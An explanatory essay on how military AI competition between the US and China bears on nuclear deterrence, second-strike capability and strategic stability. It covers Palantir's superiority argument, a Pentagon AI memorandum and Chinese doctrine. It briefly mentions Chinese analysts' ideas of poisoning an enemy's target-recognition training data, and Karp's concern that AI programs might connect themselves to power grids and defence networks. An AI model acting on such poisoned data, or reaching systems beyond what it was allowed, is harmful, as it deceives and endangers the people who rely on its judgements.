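# Military AI Competition, Deterrence and Strategic Stability

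## What deterrence and strategic stability mean, and what they rest on

Military AI competition is rival states' effort to build and deploy artificial intelligence for war before their opponents do. The United States and China lead it, while Russia, America's allies and the smaller nuclear powers either take part or have to adapt. The competition is partly a matter of nuclear strategy because the fear of nuclear retaliation has limited how far the great powers will push one another since 1945. A state that falls behind in AI can still protect itself if that limit holds, but if it fails, a lead in AI could be worth more than any military advantage since the American atomic monopoly of the late 1940s. Both sides of the debate over whether it will hold use a few concepts, most of which American strategists developed during the Cold War.

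### Deterrence and the second strike

Deterrence means dissuading an adversary from an act. A state can deter by denial, convincing the adversary that the act would fail, or by punishment, convincing it that the act would bring it more harm than gain. The two terms date from 1960, according to the Royal Australian Navy's *Deterrence by Denial* (2025). *Beyond deterrence* (2023), a study of denial strategies, credits them to the political scientist Glenn Snyder.

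Missile batteries along a coast deter an invasion by denial if the invader expects to lose its fleet. A threat to bomb the invader's cities deters by punishment, and it can work even if the invader is sure of winning the battle. AI that improves sensors, drones and planning raises a state's chances in a fight, so it directly affects deterrence by denial. It weakens deterrence by punishment only if it can stop the retaliation.

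The large nuclear powers deter each other by threatening punishment. The political scientist Robert Jervis wrote in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that an attack "makes no sense" because the victim would destroy the attacker in return, not because the victim could beat it off.

Owning nuclear weapons does not guarantee deterrence, because an enemy considering a first strike has reason to fear only the weapons that would survive it. In the 1950s many Western commentators assumed that two nuclear powers would automatically deter each other. The journalist Richard Rovere wrote that ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter any sane enemy, even one with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter (1958) calculated in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a RAND Corporation paper, that each bomber would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving an attack by that enemy,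 even if all ten stood at separate sites in heavily blast-resistant shelters.

Wohlstetter called the ability to retaliate after an attack "a capability to strike second", and strategists now call it second-strike capability. A retaliatory force must do six things: run safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, allow its commanders to decide on retaliation and pass on the order, reach enemy territory, get through the air defences, and destroy its targets despite shelters and evacuation. An attacker can study all six for years and choose when to strike.

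The economist Thomas Schelling recalled in his foreword to Colby and Gerson's *Strategic Stability* (2013) that the United States kept some bombers permanently in the air and gave up missiles that took longer to fuel than a Soviet missile took to arrive. It turned to quick-launching missiles in hardened silos and to submarines. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace explained that Britain relies on submarines alone, while Russia and China drive some of their missiles around on large trucks.

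A secure second strike makes a first strike suicidal, as a simple calculation shows. If a state has ten submarines at sea and an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of sinking each one, independently of the rest, the chance of sinking all ten is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 per cent. In the other 40 per cent of cases, at least one submarine escapes, and according to Winter-Levy a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. Two nuclear powers are in a condition of mutual assured destruction (MAD) when each can destroy the other even after being struck first.

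Lalwani listed three ways out of that condition. A state could destroy the rival's whole arsenal at once, which strategists call a splendid first strike. It could disable the rival's nuclear command and control, the sensors, networks and procedures through which leaders learn of an attack and order a response. Or it could build missile defences good enough to stop whatever missiles survived an attack. Strategists use the term counterforce for attacks on an enemy's nuclear weapons and control systems rather than its cities.

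A secure second strike also protects a state against coercion short of war. Winter-Levy pointed out that the American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's and American conventional forces are far superior, yet Washington has limited leverage over Moscow on issues Russia cares about enough to run nuclear risks. Bargaining between nuclear powers therefore depends more on resolve than on economic or conventional military strength.

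### Three kinds of stability

Early strategists borrowed the word "stability" from physics, where a stable equilibrium recovers after a disturbance. They wanted deterrence to have the same property. Schelling worried that in a severe crisis each side might strike merely because it feared the other was about to. It followed that each side should want the other's forces to be able to survive a first strike, which was a strange aim for a military establishment. When Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, told the Senate he was pleased that the Soviet Union was making its missiles harder to destroy, some senators asked why he did not prefer a vulnerable enemy. McNamara replied that the Soviets would consider attacking only if they thought their own forces were vulnerable to a first strike.

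Three related terms have grown out of this idea, and Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, separates them usefully:

- First-strike stability depends on the weapons alone: how accurate they are, how well protected, how easy to intercept. It exists when neither side would gain much by firing first.
- Crisis stability exists when neither side, in an actual confrontation, feels driven to use nuclear weapons out of fear that the other will. It requires first-strike stability, but panic, bad advice or a misread signal can destroy it even when the weapons are secure.
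- Arms-race stability exists when neither side feels pressed to expand or improve its forces to keep its deterrent.

Acton treats crisis instability and arms-race instability as products of the same fear of attack, which states act on over different timescales. In October 1969, during a border conflict with the Soviet Union, the Chinese defence minister Lin Biao thought a Soviet attack was imminent and put nuclear forces on alert, which took hours or days. In early 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev learned that the United States had examined a first-strike plan the summer before. This seems to have contributed to his decision to send missiles to Cuba, which took months. A state that responds to the same fear by building new weapons needs years.

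Cold War experts on both sides generally treated crisis stability as if it were first-strike stability, according to CISSM, a security studies centre at the University of Maryland. Acton attributes this partly to analysts being able to quantify missile accuracy but not fear. This simplification works badly for AI, because software that advises a general may change what the general does without changing anything about the missile silos.

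Governments have never agreed on what "strategic stability" means. In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union defined it as the absence of incentives for a first nuclear strike (Trenin 2019, *Strategic Stability in the Changing World*). Russian officials have since extended the term to cover missile defence and conventional imbalances. In much of the Chinese literature that Acton surveyed in 2013, when China's arsenal was much smaller, writers argued that stability requires rough symmetry, and so doubted that the concept applied to China and the United States.

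*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) offers the definition of stability best suited to AI. Under this definition, a relationship is stable when the countries in it perceive a stable balance of capabilities and intentions, so that war should occur only if it is deliberate. A government may still go to war if it decides that its core interests require it. But a stable relationship should not produce wars that start because of a false alarm or an accident, or because one side believed that waiting was too dangerous. People most often fear that AI will cause wars of these kinds.

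Horowitz's definition fits preventive attacks awkwardly. A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, while a pre-emptive attack answers a strike that the attacker thinks is coming. A state that bombed a rival's data centres because it feared what the balance of power would be in five years would be acting deliberately. But it would hardly perceive the balance as stable, so the case still counts as instability under his wording.

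### Two complications

The first complication is the security dilemma, in which much of what a state does to make itself safer makes others less safe. Jervis's example is the British navy. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any such fleet could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies. Even if neither side wants a war, each interprets the other's precautions as preparations for war and takes more precautions of its own.

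Jervis argued that the security dilemma is milder when defence is easier than attack and when defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. Secure nuclear arsenals also make it milder, because both sides can have a second-strike capability at the same time. In 1978 the United States spent less than one per cent of its national income on deterring a direct attack, and a state could offset a rival's spending on first-strike weapons by spending much less itself. The cost-exchange ratio, which is the amount one side must spend to offset each dollar the other spends, therefore favoured the defender.

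Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, disagrees, arguing that great powers always face the dilemma and that it almost always makes them compete. If Rosato is right, reassurance will do little to slow a race in military AI. On Jervis's view, much depends on what the systems do, and AI looks like a poor candidate for reassurance. Software that picks out missile launchers in satellite images can warn of an attack or help carry one out, and a rival cannot easily tell which use its owner intends.

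The second complication is the stability-instability paradox, which holds that the safer two states feel from all-out nuclear war, the freer they may feel to fight smaller ones. Michael Krepon's *The Stability-Instability Paradox* (2010), a post on the blog Arms Control Wonk, traces the idea to the British strategist B. H. Liddell Hart, who suggested in 1954 that the hydrogen bomb would make limited wars more likely as it made total war less likely. Writers usually cite a 1965 essay by Snyder for the paradox, but Krepon found that later writers leave out a hedge Snyder added: "but one could argue precisely the opposite."

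The record only partly supports the paradox. India and Pakistan fought over Kargil in 1999, a year after both tested nuclear weapons, and again for several days in May 2025, when India launched airstrikes deep inside Pakistan. Neither conflict became nuclear. But Krepon also notes that Washington and Moscow felt less safe as their arsenals grew, which undermines the premise that large arsenals bring a sense of stability. The paradox matters for AI because it implies that better drones and targeting could still decide a conventional war over an island or a border, even if nobody can disarm a nuclear rival.

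### The post-war security order

The nuclear side of the post-war security order consists of survivable arsenals, American alliances, arms-control treaties and the taboo on using nuclear weapons. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, describes much of the order's current state.

No rival can yet count on destroying the American or Russian arsenal, and China is expanding its own. The alliances remain in place, though in March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron announced a larger French arsenal and a policy of "forward deterrence" to strengthen the security of other European states. The treaties have weakened the most. New START, the last limit on American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May without a consensus document. The taboo against using nuclear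 weapons has held since Nagasaki, although in August 2026 Elbridge Colby, the US under secretary of war for policy, called for "rationally employable, limited options" to manage escalation.

American alliances rest on extended deterrence, a promise to defend an ally with nuclear weapons if necessary. This can conflict with strategic stability, because the promise is hard to believe if mutual vulnerability would make using the weapons suicidal. Schelling, who did as much as anyone to make stability a goal of policy, also advised President Kennedy during the Berlin crisis of 1961 to plan for "a war of nerve", in which a few nuclear detonations would signal resolve to Moscow. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, an essay on Schelling's work, argues that the United States pursued both stability and a credible promise to its allies because accepting mutual vulnerability made Western Europe much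 harder to defend. An American lead in AI could revive this conflict by making the promise more credible and a rival's arsenal less secure.

### Three things called military AI

People use "military AI" for at least three technologies, which affect deterrence in different ways.

Narrow systems for sensing and targeting do one task, such as finding a truck-mounted missile in drone footage or a submarine in ocean noise. The US Navy's Task Force Ocean sought to build oceanographic datasets and train software to outperform people at tracking. These systems matter mainly for first-strike stability, because they could make hidden weapons easier to find.

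General models, including the large language models behind chatbots, can summarise intelligence, draft plans and advise commanders. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told senators that AI would "enable and accelerate human decision-making" in nuclear command and control, according to the Modern War Institute at West Point. Such uses could undermine crisis stability. Horowitz stresses automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgement, and cites the friendly-fire deaths of 2003, when Patriot missile crews wrongly trusted a system that misidentified aircraft.

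AI that speeds up weapons research is the most speculative of the three and potentially the most important. Superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks, might design new sensors, missile defences or cyberweapons faster than a rival could respond. Horowitz leaves out this possibility and analyses only systems built for specific tasks. Evidence that today's tracking software cannot find submarines is therefore little help in predicting what a much more capable system might invent.

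### Five views and where they part

Five views of what AI will do to deterrence dominate the debate:

- Superiority in military AI deters war, because a rival that expects to lose will not start one.
- Nuclear deterrence will limit any lead in AI, because a state that can still retaliate can refuse demands that threaten its survival.
- A large lead in AI could break nuclear deterrence, by giving its holder the means to find, disable or intercept a rival's weapons.
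- Rivals will deter each other by threatening to sabotage any bid for AI dominance, an arrangement that its proponents call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).
- Racing is itself the danger, because states in a hurry will field unreliable systems and frighten one another into war.

Much of the disagreement is about whether AI can find and destroy a nuclear arsenal. People who expect deterrence to hold think it cannot, at least not with the certainty that a first strike requires, while people who think a lead in AI could break deterrence believe it might. Those who trust superiority to keep the peace and those who fear the race also disagree about whether AI makes crises more likely to escalate. The case for superiority also depends on turning industrial capacity in AI, meaning chips, data centres and skilled people, into military power, which is far from automatic. A further disagreement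 is whether the race could give one side a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder can get its way against any rival. The case for sabotage depends on governments believing that it could, since few would risk a war to stop a rival that had no such advantage to gain.

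## The view that superiority in military AI deters war

People who want the United States to lead in military AI usually argue that the lead would help prevent a war as well as win one. They reason that a government will not order an attack it expects to fail, so a country can keep the peace by having the best weapons, which in this century will depend on AI. Palantir Technologies, an American company that sells data-analysis software to armed forces and intelligence agencies, has made the argument most forcefully. The US Department of War now pursues superiority as official policy. The Chinese military does too, which supports one part of the argument and complicates another.

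### Palantir's case

Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, and Nicholas Zamiska, its head of corporate affairs, declare in *The Technological Republic, in brief* that "the atomic age is ending" and that a new era of deterrence, built on AI, is about to begin. The text condenses their 2025 book, *The Technological Republic*, into 22 points. Palantir posted it on X in April 2026, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures ‘harmful’ and ‘middling’* that it drew 32 million views within days.

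Several of the other points support this claim. One is that hard power in this century will depend on software. Another is that America's adversaries will build AI weapons without stopping to debate the merits, so the only open questions are who else will build them and for what purpose. A third is that American power has made possible a very long peace between the great powers. A fourth is that the "postwar neutering" of Germany and Japan must end, because German weakness is harming Europe and Japanese pacifism could shift the balance of power in Asia.

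Karp and Zamiska make a more careful historical argument in an excerpt from the book, published by The Free Press in February 2025. They argue that American military supremacy, and not the bomb alone, helped preserve the long peace. They expect aircraft carriers and fighter jets to become accessories to AI, and drone swarms to find and kill enemies at a fraction of the cost of conventional weapons. The Pentagon asked for $1.8 billion for AI in 2024, or 0.2 per cent of a proposed budget of $886 billion. Karp and Zamiska want a new Manhattan Project that joins the government to the technology industry.

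Karp (2023) first made much of this argument in *Our Oppenheimer Moment*, a New York Times essay published in July 2023 in response to calls for a pause in AI development. He granted that combining weapons with increasingly autonomous software brings risks, and he wanted barriers to stop AI programs from connecting themselves to power grids and defence networks. But he thought rivals would punish any hesitation. He quoted Schelling's remark that "the power to hurt is bargaining power" and concluded that a durable peace often requires a credible threat of war. He has not softened this view since, and in September 2026 he warned that being left behind in AI may endanger countries more than the technology's harmful effects do, according to the news agency IANS's *Being left behind in AI poses biggest risk to countries* (2026).

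Palantir would profit if governments accepted this argument. Karp acknowledged in the 2023 essay that the company has a stake in the debate, since American and allied agencies use its software to select targets, plan missions and study satellite images. He added that its interests and the country's are "fundamentally aligned". When Google declined to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, after staff protests in 2018, Palantir took over the work. More spending on military software would benefit Palantir whether or not it deterred war, so the company's confidence is weak evidence for the argument.

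The long peace is not strong evidence either. American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953, although few people then counted China as a great power. The American atomic monopoly, about as large a lead as any country has had, did not stop the Soviet Union from blockading Berlin in 1948. For most of the period since, nuclear weapons and American conventional strength have coexisted, so nobody can say how much of the peace each produced.

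### The Pentagon's orders

Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, turned the pursuit of superiority into instructions in a six-page memorandum that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January. He calls military AI a race for the foreseeable future, tells the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force and gives "speed wins" as a governing principle. Seven Pace-Setting Projects are to lead the way:

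- Swarm Forge pairs elite units with technology developers to find new ways of fighting with AI and against it.
- Agent Network develops AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, to help manage battles.
- Ender's Foundry improves the simulations in which the forces test ideas and train.
- Open Arsenal aims to turn technical intelligence into weapons in hours instead of years.
- Project Grant concerns deterrence.
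- GenAI.mil puts commercial AI models in the hands of the department's three million staff.
- Enterprise Agents applies AI agents to office work.

Hegseth describes Project Grant in a single sentence, writing that it should move deterrence "from static postures and speculation to dynamic pressure with interpretable results". He may mean that instead of stationing forces abroad and guessing whether they deter anyone, as they do today, planners would vary deployments and exercises, measure how a rival reacts, and adjust. This would give planners evidence they lack, because nobody can observe the attacks that deterrence prevents. But a rival could mistake constant, shifting pressure for preparations to attack, and Hegseth does not explain how the project would avoid this.

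The rest of the memorandum aims to remove delay. Suppliers must make it possible to field their newest models within 30 days of public release, and a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive any requirement that is not in statute. Contracts for AI services must allow "any lawful use". Lawyers at Holland & Knight expect this term to conflict with vendors' own safety rules (*Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*).

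Hegseth also tells the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". He does not define alignment, which AI researchers use to mean how far a system does what its makers and users intend. His judgement is much harder to defend for an agent that helps to run a battle than for a chatbot that drafts memos, where a person can correct a mistake, but he does not distinguish between the two.

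The strategy treats the race as more about adopting AI than inventing it. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026) supports that emphasis but identifies three ways the plan could fail. Sharing data widely gives hackers and spies more to attack. The 30-day rule could deepen reliance on a few AI companies. The department may also not be able to make its own branches comply, which the institute considers the hardest problem.

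The record so far justifies that last worry. This is the Pentagon's third AI-acceleration strategy in four years, according to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026). Hegseth had to order the branches to hand over data catalogues that a May 2021 memorandum had already required. The department's 12 January press release, *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, listed xAI's Grok among the models on GenAI.mil, but officials announced its arrival there, along with ChatGPT's, only on 31 August (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, 2026).

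In September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026) obtained a memorandum of 30 November that sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command's initial operational capability, and reported on it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The command's approved mission includes "winning the cost exchange", which means turning the cost-exchange ratio in America's favour. A new command of this kind needs legislation, but the officials in charge wrote that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress did not act.

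### China's intelligentised warfare

Chinese military writers describe their forces' modernisation in three overlapping phases. Mechanisation came first, followed by "informatisation", which built the force around information and networks. The current phase is "intelligentisation", in which AI and automation drive how the force plans and fights. In *China and AI-Military Integration*, Yuan (2026) traces the doctrine through Chinese official documents, military newspapers and journals.

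The People's Liberation Army (PLA) has set 2035 as a milestone for defence modernisation, with intelligentisation as a pillar of the "world-class" military it wants to become. A goal for 2027, the PLA's centenary, is to advance informatisation and intelligentisation in parallel. At the 2022 Communist Party congress, Xi Jinping called for a powerful system of strategic deterrence and, in the same passage, for faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat forces.

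The Chinese writers Yuan surveys expect AI to help mainly by making decisions faster and better. They adopt an American model of combat, the OODA loop, in which a commander observes, orients, decides and acts, and the side that completes the cycle faster gains the advantage. AI would speed up every stage by processing sensor data, simulating the enemy's options and predicting what comes next. Some of these writers hope the PLA can "overtake on the curve", a phrase that likens a change of technology to a bend in the road where a trailing driver can pass the leader. Yuan judges that China has not yet overtaken the United States in military AI but is closing the gap rapidly.

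Chinese procurement is consistent with the doctrine. The Foreign Policy Research Institute cites a Georgetown University study of 2,857 notices of AI-related PLA contract awards from 2023 and 2024. The study found that state-owned companies and defence research institutes were the main suppliers, but that a growing number of newer suppliers also won contracts.

These Chinese texts discuss risks more than Hegseth's memorandum does. Yuan reports that analysts still have little trust in AI and insist on human intervention in nuclear command and control. Such writers do not command forces, and articles in state-run outlets partly reflect what Beijing wants foreigners to read, so their caution may be a poor guide to what the PLA will field. The targets for 2027 and 2035 are firmer evidence, and they support Karp's prediction that rivals will build AI weapons.

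### How the lead is supposed to deter

Karp, Zamiska and Hegseth assert that superiority deters without spelling out how. Deterrence by denial is the most plausible mechanism. Take a state preparing to invade an island by sea:

1. The defender's software combs through satellite, radar and drone data and detects the build-up early, so the invader loses surprise.
2. The defender's command system matches targets to weapons faster, which shortens the "kill chain" between finding a ship and hitting it. More of the fleet sinks before it lands.
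3. Cheap drones allow the defender to keep attacking after it has run short of expensive missiles.
4. The invader's planners foresee all this, tell their leaders that the invasion would probably fail, and the leaders call it off.

The fourth step requires the invader to recognise that its chance of success has fallen. Suppose it values the island at 100 and expects a war to do it 30 worth of damage, whether or not it wins. Invading is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 30 per cent. At 50 per cent the invasion is worth 20 on average, and at 20 per cent it is worth minus 10. If AI lets the defender cut that chance from 50 to 20 per cent, it should prevent the war. But if the invader still believes its chance is 50 per cent, it will attack, and the defender will have to fight.

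The mechanism also works only if AI helps the defender more than the attacker, and a general lead in military AI does not guarantee that. Sensors and drones that can find an invasion fleet can also find the coastal missile batteries waiting for it. Hegseth's stated aim is to make American forces "more lethal and efficient", but greater lethality can help either an attacker or a defender.

These steps also don't show that the atomic age is ending. Karp quotes Schelling's line about the power to hurt, but that line describes deterrence by punishment, whereas targeting software mostly changes who wins a battle. If a nuclear power had better AI, other states would have a second reason not to attack it, and they would still fear retaliation.

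### Deterring with what must stay secret

A capability can deter a rival only if the rival knows about it. Many weapons, such as tanks, still work after the enemy has seen them, but other capabilities fail once the enemy understands them. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, call the second kind clandestine capabilities. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, but its leaders kept this secret because they feared the Soviets would make the submarines quieter. A spy ring revealed it, the Soviets responded, and the United States needed years to recover part of its lost tracking ability.

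A state with such a capability has three unattractive choices. If it hides the capability, rivals remain "unaware of, and unimpressed by, the real balance of power", as *Conceal or Reveal*, Green and Long's longer article of 2019–20, puts it. If it announces the capability without proof, rivals may assume it is bluffing. If it demonstrates the capability, they can start work on a countermeasure. In 2016 Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, described the Pentagon's compromise: "We will reveal for deterrence, and we will conceal for war-fighting advantage."

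Secrecy also hinders a government's own planning, because officials can hardly build a deterrence policy around systems they know so little about. Green and Long describe classified war games in which many players lack clearance for the most secret programmes. The organisers ask them to trust that certain capabilities exist and will work, which one participant called "magic pixie dust".

Military AI shares these problems to different degrees. A country can show its drones in parades and exercises and let foreigners count the factories, but target-recognition software is much harder to show. In 2023, Karp himself called AI's capabilities "far less visible" than the bomb's. Software can also lose its value quickly once a rival learns how it works. Chinese analysts cited by Yuan discuss changing the appearance of mobile missile launchers to fool an enemy's sensors, and contaminating the data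 used to train the enemy's recognition software. Either is likely to cost far less than redesigning a submarine.

Green and Long conclude in *Conceal or Reveal* that states are more likely to signal a secret capability when others could duplicate it anyway and when the adversary may struggle to counter it. In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration released intercepts of Soviet air-defence radio to prove that Moscow was lying. The ability to listen in was useful but not unique, and the Soviet air-defence bureaucracy was likely to resist overhauling its communications. By contrast, American officials seem to have kept quiet about Canopy Wing, an alleged programme of the early 1980s to disrupt Soviet command systems, because the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses it targeted fairly easily.

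By these criteria, the commercial models that Hegseth wants to field within 30 days are the safest part of American military AI to reveal, because anyone can study them once they are public. For the same reason, they give the least lasting lead. Hegseth claims in his memorandum that two decades of combat data give the United States an advantage that no other military can copy, but the department would want to keep that data secret.

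Supporters of superiority have three replies. The first is that a state can show what a weapon does while hiding how it works. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft worked but fed them false information about how. The CIA reported in 1988 that it had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter stealth, but Green and Long say only that the disclosure "may have bolstered deterrence". An article in War on the Rocks lists the unveiling of the B-2 and F-117 stealth aircraft among the successes of selective disclosure. CSBA, a defence think tank in Washington, urges the Pentagon to plan such disclosures and notes that China and Russia already make them.

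Another reply is that revealing a system does little harm if the version a rival has seen is obsolete within a month. Hegseth wants to push updates "faster than the enemy can adapt". Updating that quickly may protect a system's value in war, but it does less for deterrence, because a rival that cannot keep up with the updates also cannot tell how good the current version is.

The last reply is that using military AI in combat shows rivals what it can do. American forces used Palantir's Maven system with Anthropic's Claude model in the Iran war of 2026. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that this made clear that AI is now central to how America fights. Chinese planners will certainly have noticed, but they will also know that Iran is much weaker than China, so they learned more from the war about the speed of American targeting than about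 the likely result of a war over Taiwan.

### When both sides seek superiority

Unlike a secure second strike, superiority can belong to only one of two rivals. If the United States and China each rely for their safety on being ahead of the other in military AI, every success by one makes the other less safe and gives it a reason to work faster.

Falling behind can even make a state more willing to fight. In the island example, peace was worth zero to the invader. If the invader instead expects the defender's lead to keep growing and its own position to worsen, waiting might be worth minus 20. An invasion with a 20 per cent chance of success, worth minus 10, would then be better than peace. The defender's lead makes the attack likely to fail, but the expectation that the lead will grow gives the invader a reason to attack now, which is the logic of a preventive attack.

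Both sides could also believe that they were ahead. Generals in the Cold War could count missiles, but satellite photographs cannot show how well a targeting model performs. Yuan reports a worry among Chinese analysts that AI's "black box" nature stops either side from judging how the other's systems will decide and act in a crisis. The same opacity makes the balance of power hard to judge in peacetime. If each government trusts its own tests and discounts its rival's claims, neither will expect to lose, so neither will be deterred.

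Karp and Zamiska would answer that the two sides have different purposes. They ask who will build AI weapons "and for what purpose", and they trust the United States to use a lead to protect the peace. Beijing has no reason to share that trust. Chinese analysts in Yuan's survey fear that American AI could find China's missile launchers and threaten its ability to retaliate, whatever Washington says it intends.

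Their better answer is that China will build these weapons in any case, so American restraint would only leave America weaker. The timing offers some support, since a Chinese defence ministry spokesperson was already calling intelligent military systems a major global trend in November 2020, more than five years before Hegseth's memorandum. But this does not show that China would move equally fast whatever the United States did. Yuan finds nuclear powers pursuing AI for command and control on the assumption that the others are doing the same, which suggests that each side's pace depends partly on the other's. The argument about restraint is also a good reason for the United States not to fall behind, but it does not establish Palantir's case for superiority, because keeping level with China would be enough to avoid falling behind.

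A lead must also last to keep deterring. Hegseth named the team setting up the drone command Project Agincourt, after the battle of 1415 in which outnumbered English archers beat a French army in heavy armour. But as Vincent points out, France had won the Hundred Years' War by about 1453.

The case is more convincing without the demand for superiority. A defender needs only enough sensors, drones and missiles to defeat a particular attack, and where technology favours the defence, both sides of a border can have this ability at the same time. Palantir's call to rearm Germany and Japan fits this version well, since their forces are close to where Russia or China might attack. Under a strategy of denial, however, the Pentagon would rank AI projects by how much harder they make an invasion, rather than by "speed and impact", as Hegseth's memorandum directs.

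## The view that nuclear deterrence will limit any lead in AI

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani directly oppose Palantir's claim that the atomic age is ending. In their Foreign Affairs article *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025), they argued that AI will strengthen the states that lead in it but will not let them dictate to a rival that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons. They developed the argument in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. It combines two claims, either of which could be wrong without the other: that a state with a secure second strike can refuse the demands of a much stronger rival, and that AI is unlikely to take the second strike away.

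A commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that the winner of the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) will not "rule the world" if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact. AGI here means systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The commentary also argues that if AGI undermines deterrence, the world will become much more dangerous whoever wins, because threatened states will take large risks to keep their ability to retaliate.

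### A contest of resolve

Winter-Levy and Lalwani's main example is Washington's limited leverage over Russia, even though the American economy is fifteen times larger. They add North Korea, which also resists American pressure although its economy is nearly a thousand times smaller. Winter-Levy says the "balance of nerves" decides such contests. The side that cares more about the outcome will accept a higher risk of nuclear war, and the other side will back down first.

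The weaker state can deter the stronger one without threatening a suicidal attack, by making what Schelling called a threat that leaves something to chance. Russia, for example, could put its nuclear forces on alert or fire a single battlefield nuclear weapon, and each step would raise the odds of an all-out war that neither government had chosen.

Suppose the United States values some concession from Russia at 10, Russia values refusing it at 100, and each would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. The United States should press its demand only while the risk of war stays below about 1 per cent, but Russia should hold out until the risk reaches 10 per cent. If Russia can push the risk to 2 per cent, the United States should give way. A bigger economy or better drones would not change these numbers. AI would matter only if it reduced the damage Russia could do.

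The Russian and North Korean examples are weaker evidence than they look. Winter-Levy also cites Vietnam and the Taliban, who defeated a far more advanced United States, to show that technological dominance does not automatically bring political dominance. Neither had nuclear weapons, so something other than nuclear deterrence may partly explain why the United States has struggled to impose its will on Russia and North Korea.

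The argument is most convincing for a state's vital interests, such as its territory and the survival of its government. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling distinguished threats to defend the homeland, which are credible even if nobody states them, from threats to fight abroad, which a government has to make credible. Jervis thought that defenders usually have the advantage in contests of resolve because they tend to value the stakes more, the challenger has to start the crisis, and even a limited challenge makes defenders wonder where the challenger will stop.

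Resolve alone is not enough to predict which government would back down over Taiwan. Beijing regards the island as its own territory and so may care more about it than Washington does, but Beijing would also have to start the war. The conventional balance, and with it military AI, could therefore matter more over Taiwan than in an attack on either homeland.

Contests of this kind are also dangerous. *Revisiting the stability–instability paradox in AI-enabled warfare* (2024) argues that a nuclear stalemate does not reliably limit a conflict, because even low-level aggression between nuclear powers raises the risk of an unintended detonation. Winter-Levy would probably accept much of this, since the limit he describes exists only because a conflict could escalate out of control.

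### From Schelling to Jervis

The argument is much older than modern AI. In 1946 the strategist Bernard Brodie wrote that the main purpose of armed forces had been to win wars but would now be to avert them. Schelling then explained how states could still bargain when neither could win, by competing in their willingness to take risks.

Jervis argued in *Why Nuclear Superiority Doesn't Matter* (1979) that superiority no longer guaranteed victory once both superpowers could destroy each other's cities after absorbing an attack. In *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989), he predicted that political outcomes would "not be closely related to either the nuclear or the conventional balance". Winter-Levy and Lalwani in effect extend this prediction to the balance in AI.

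Critics point out that governments have not acted as if they believed the theory. Brendan Rittenhouse Green's *The Revolution that Failed*, the subject of H-Diplo's *Roundtable XXIII-11*, examines why the superpowers continued their arms race between 1969 and 1979 if large arsenals had made it pointless. In Francis Gavin's *Book Review Roundtable*, a retrospective on Jervis's book, the political scientist Nina Tannenwald notes that American leaders kept pursuing missile defence and nuclear superiority.

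Jervis conceded in his reply that American leaders had hoped to escape mutual vulnerability more than he had realised. But he maintained that both sides still treated all-out war as an unimaginable disaster in bargaining and in crises. This defence preserves the part of the theory that matters most for AI, but it also implies that secure second-strike forces will not stop states from racing.

### The demand for certainty

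An attacker who wants to escape retaliation has to disable every weapon that could reach it, all at about the same time. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (2026), a summary of the interview, considers a strike that is 95 per cent effective. Such a strike would leave 30 warheads from an arsenal of 600.

Lalwani asks what a president would do if told that an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon. To act on the claim, the president would have to believe that the system had identified every decoy and every piece of false data, and then launch hundreds or even thousands of nuclear weapons based on that belief.

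Nobody could test the plan beforehand. A navy cannot practise sinking all of a rival's submarines at once, and testing malware on a rival's nuclear command network might look like the start of an attack. Programmers would have to test the malware on a model of the network, built from what their spies had learned. Even cutting leaders off from their forces might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may order a nuclear response if the country has been destroyed, and in the Cold War the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or the Dead Hand, to retaliate if its leaders were dead.

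McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, thought that very little damage would be enough to deter. Boyd (2016) quotes his view that a decision that brought one hydrogen bomb down on one of a country's own cities "would be recognized in advance as a catastrophic blunder".

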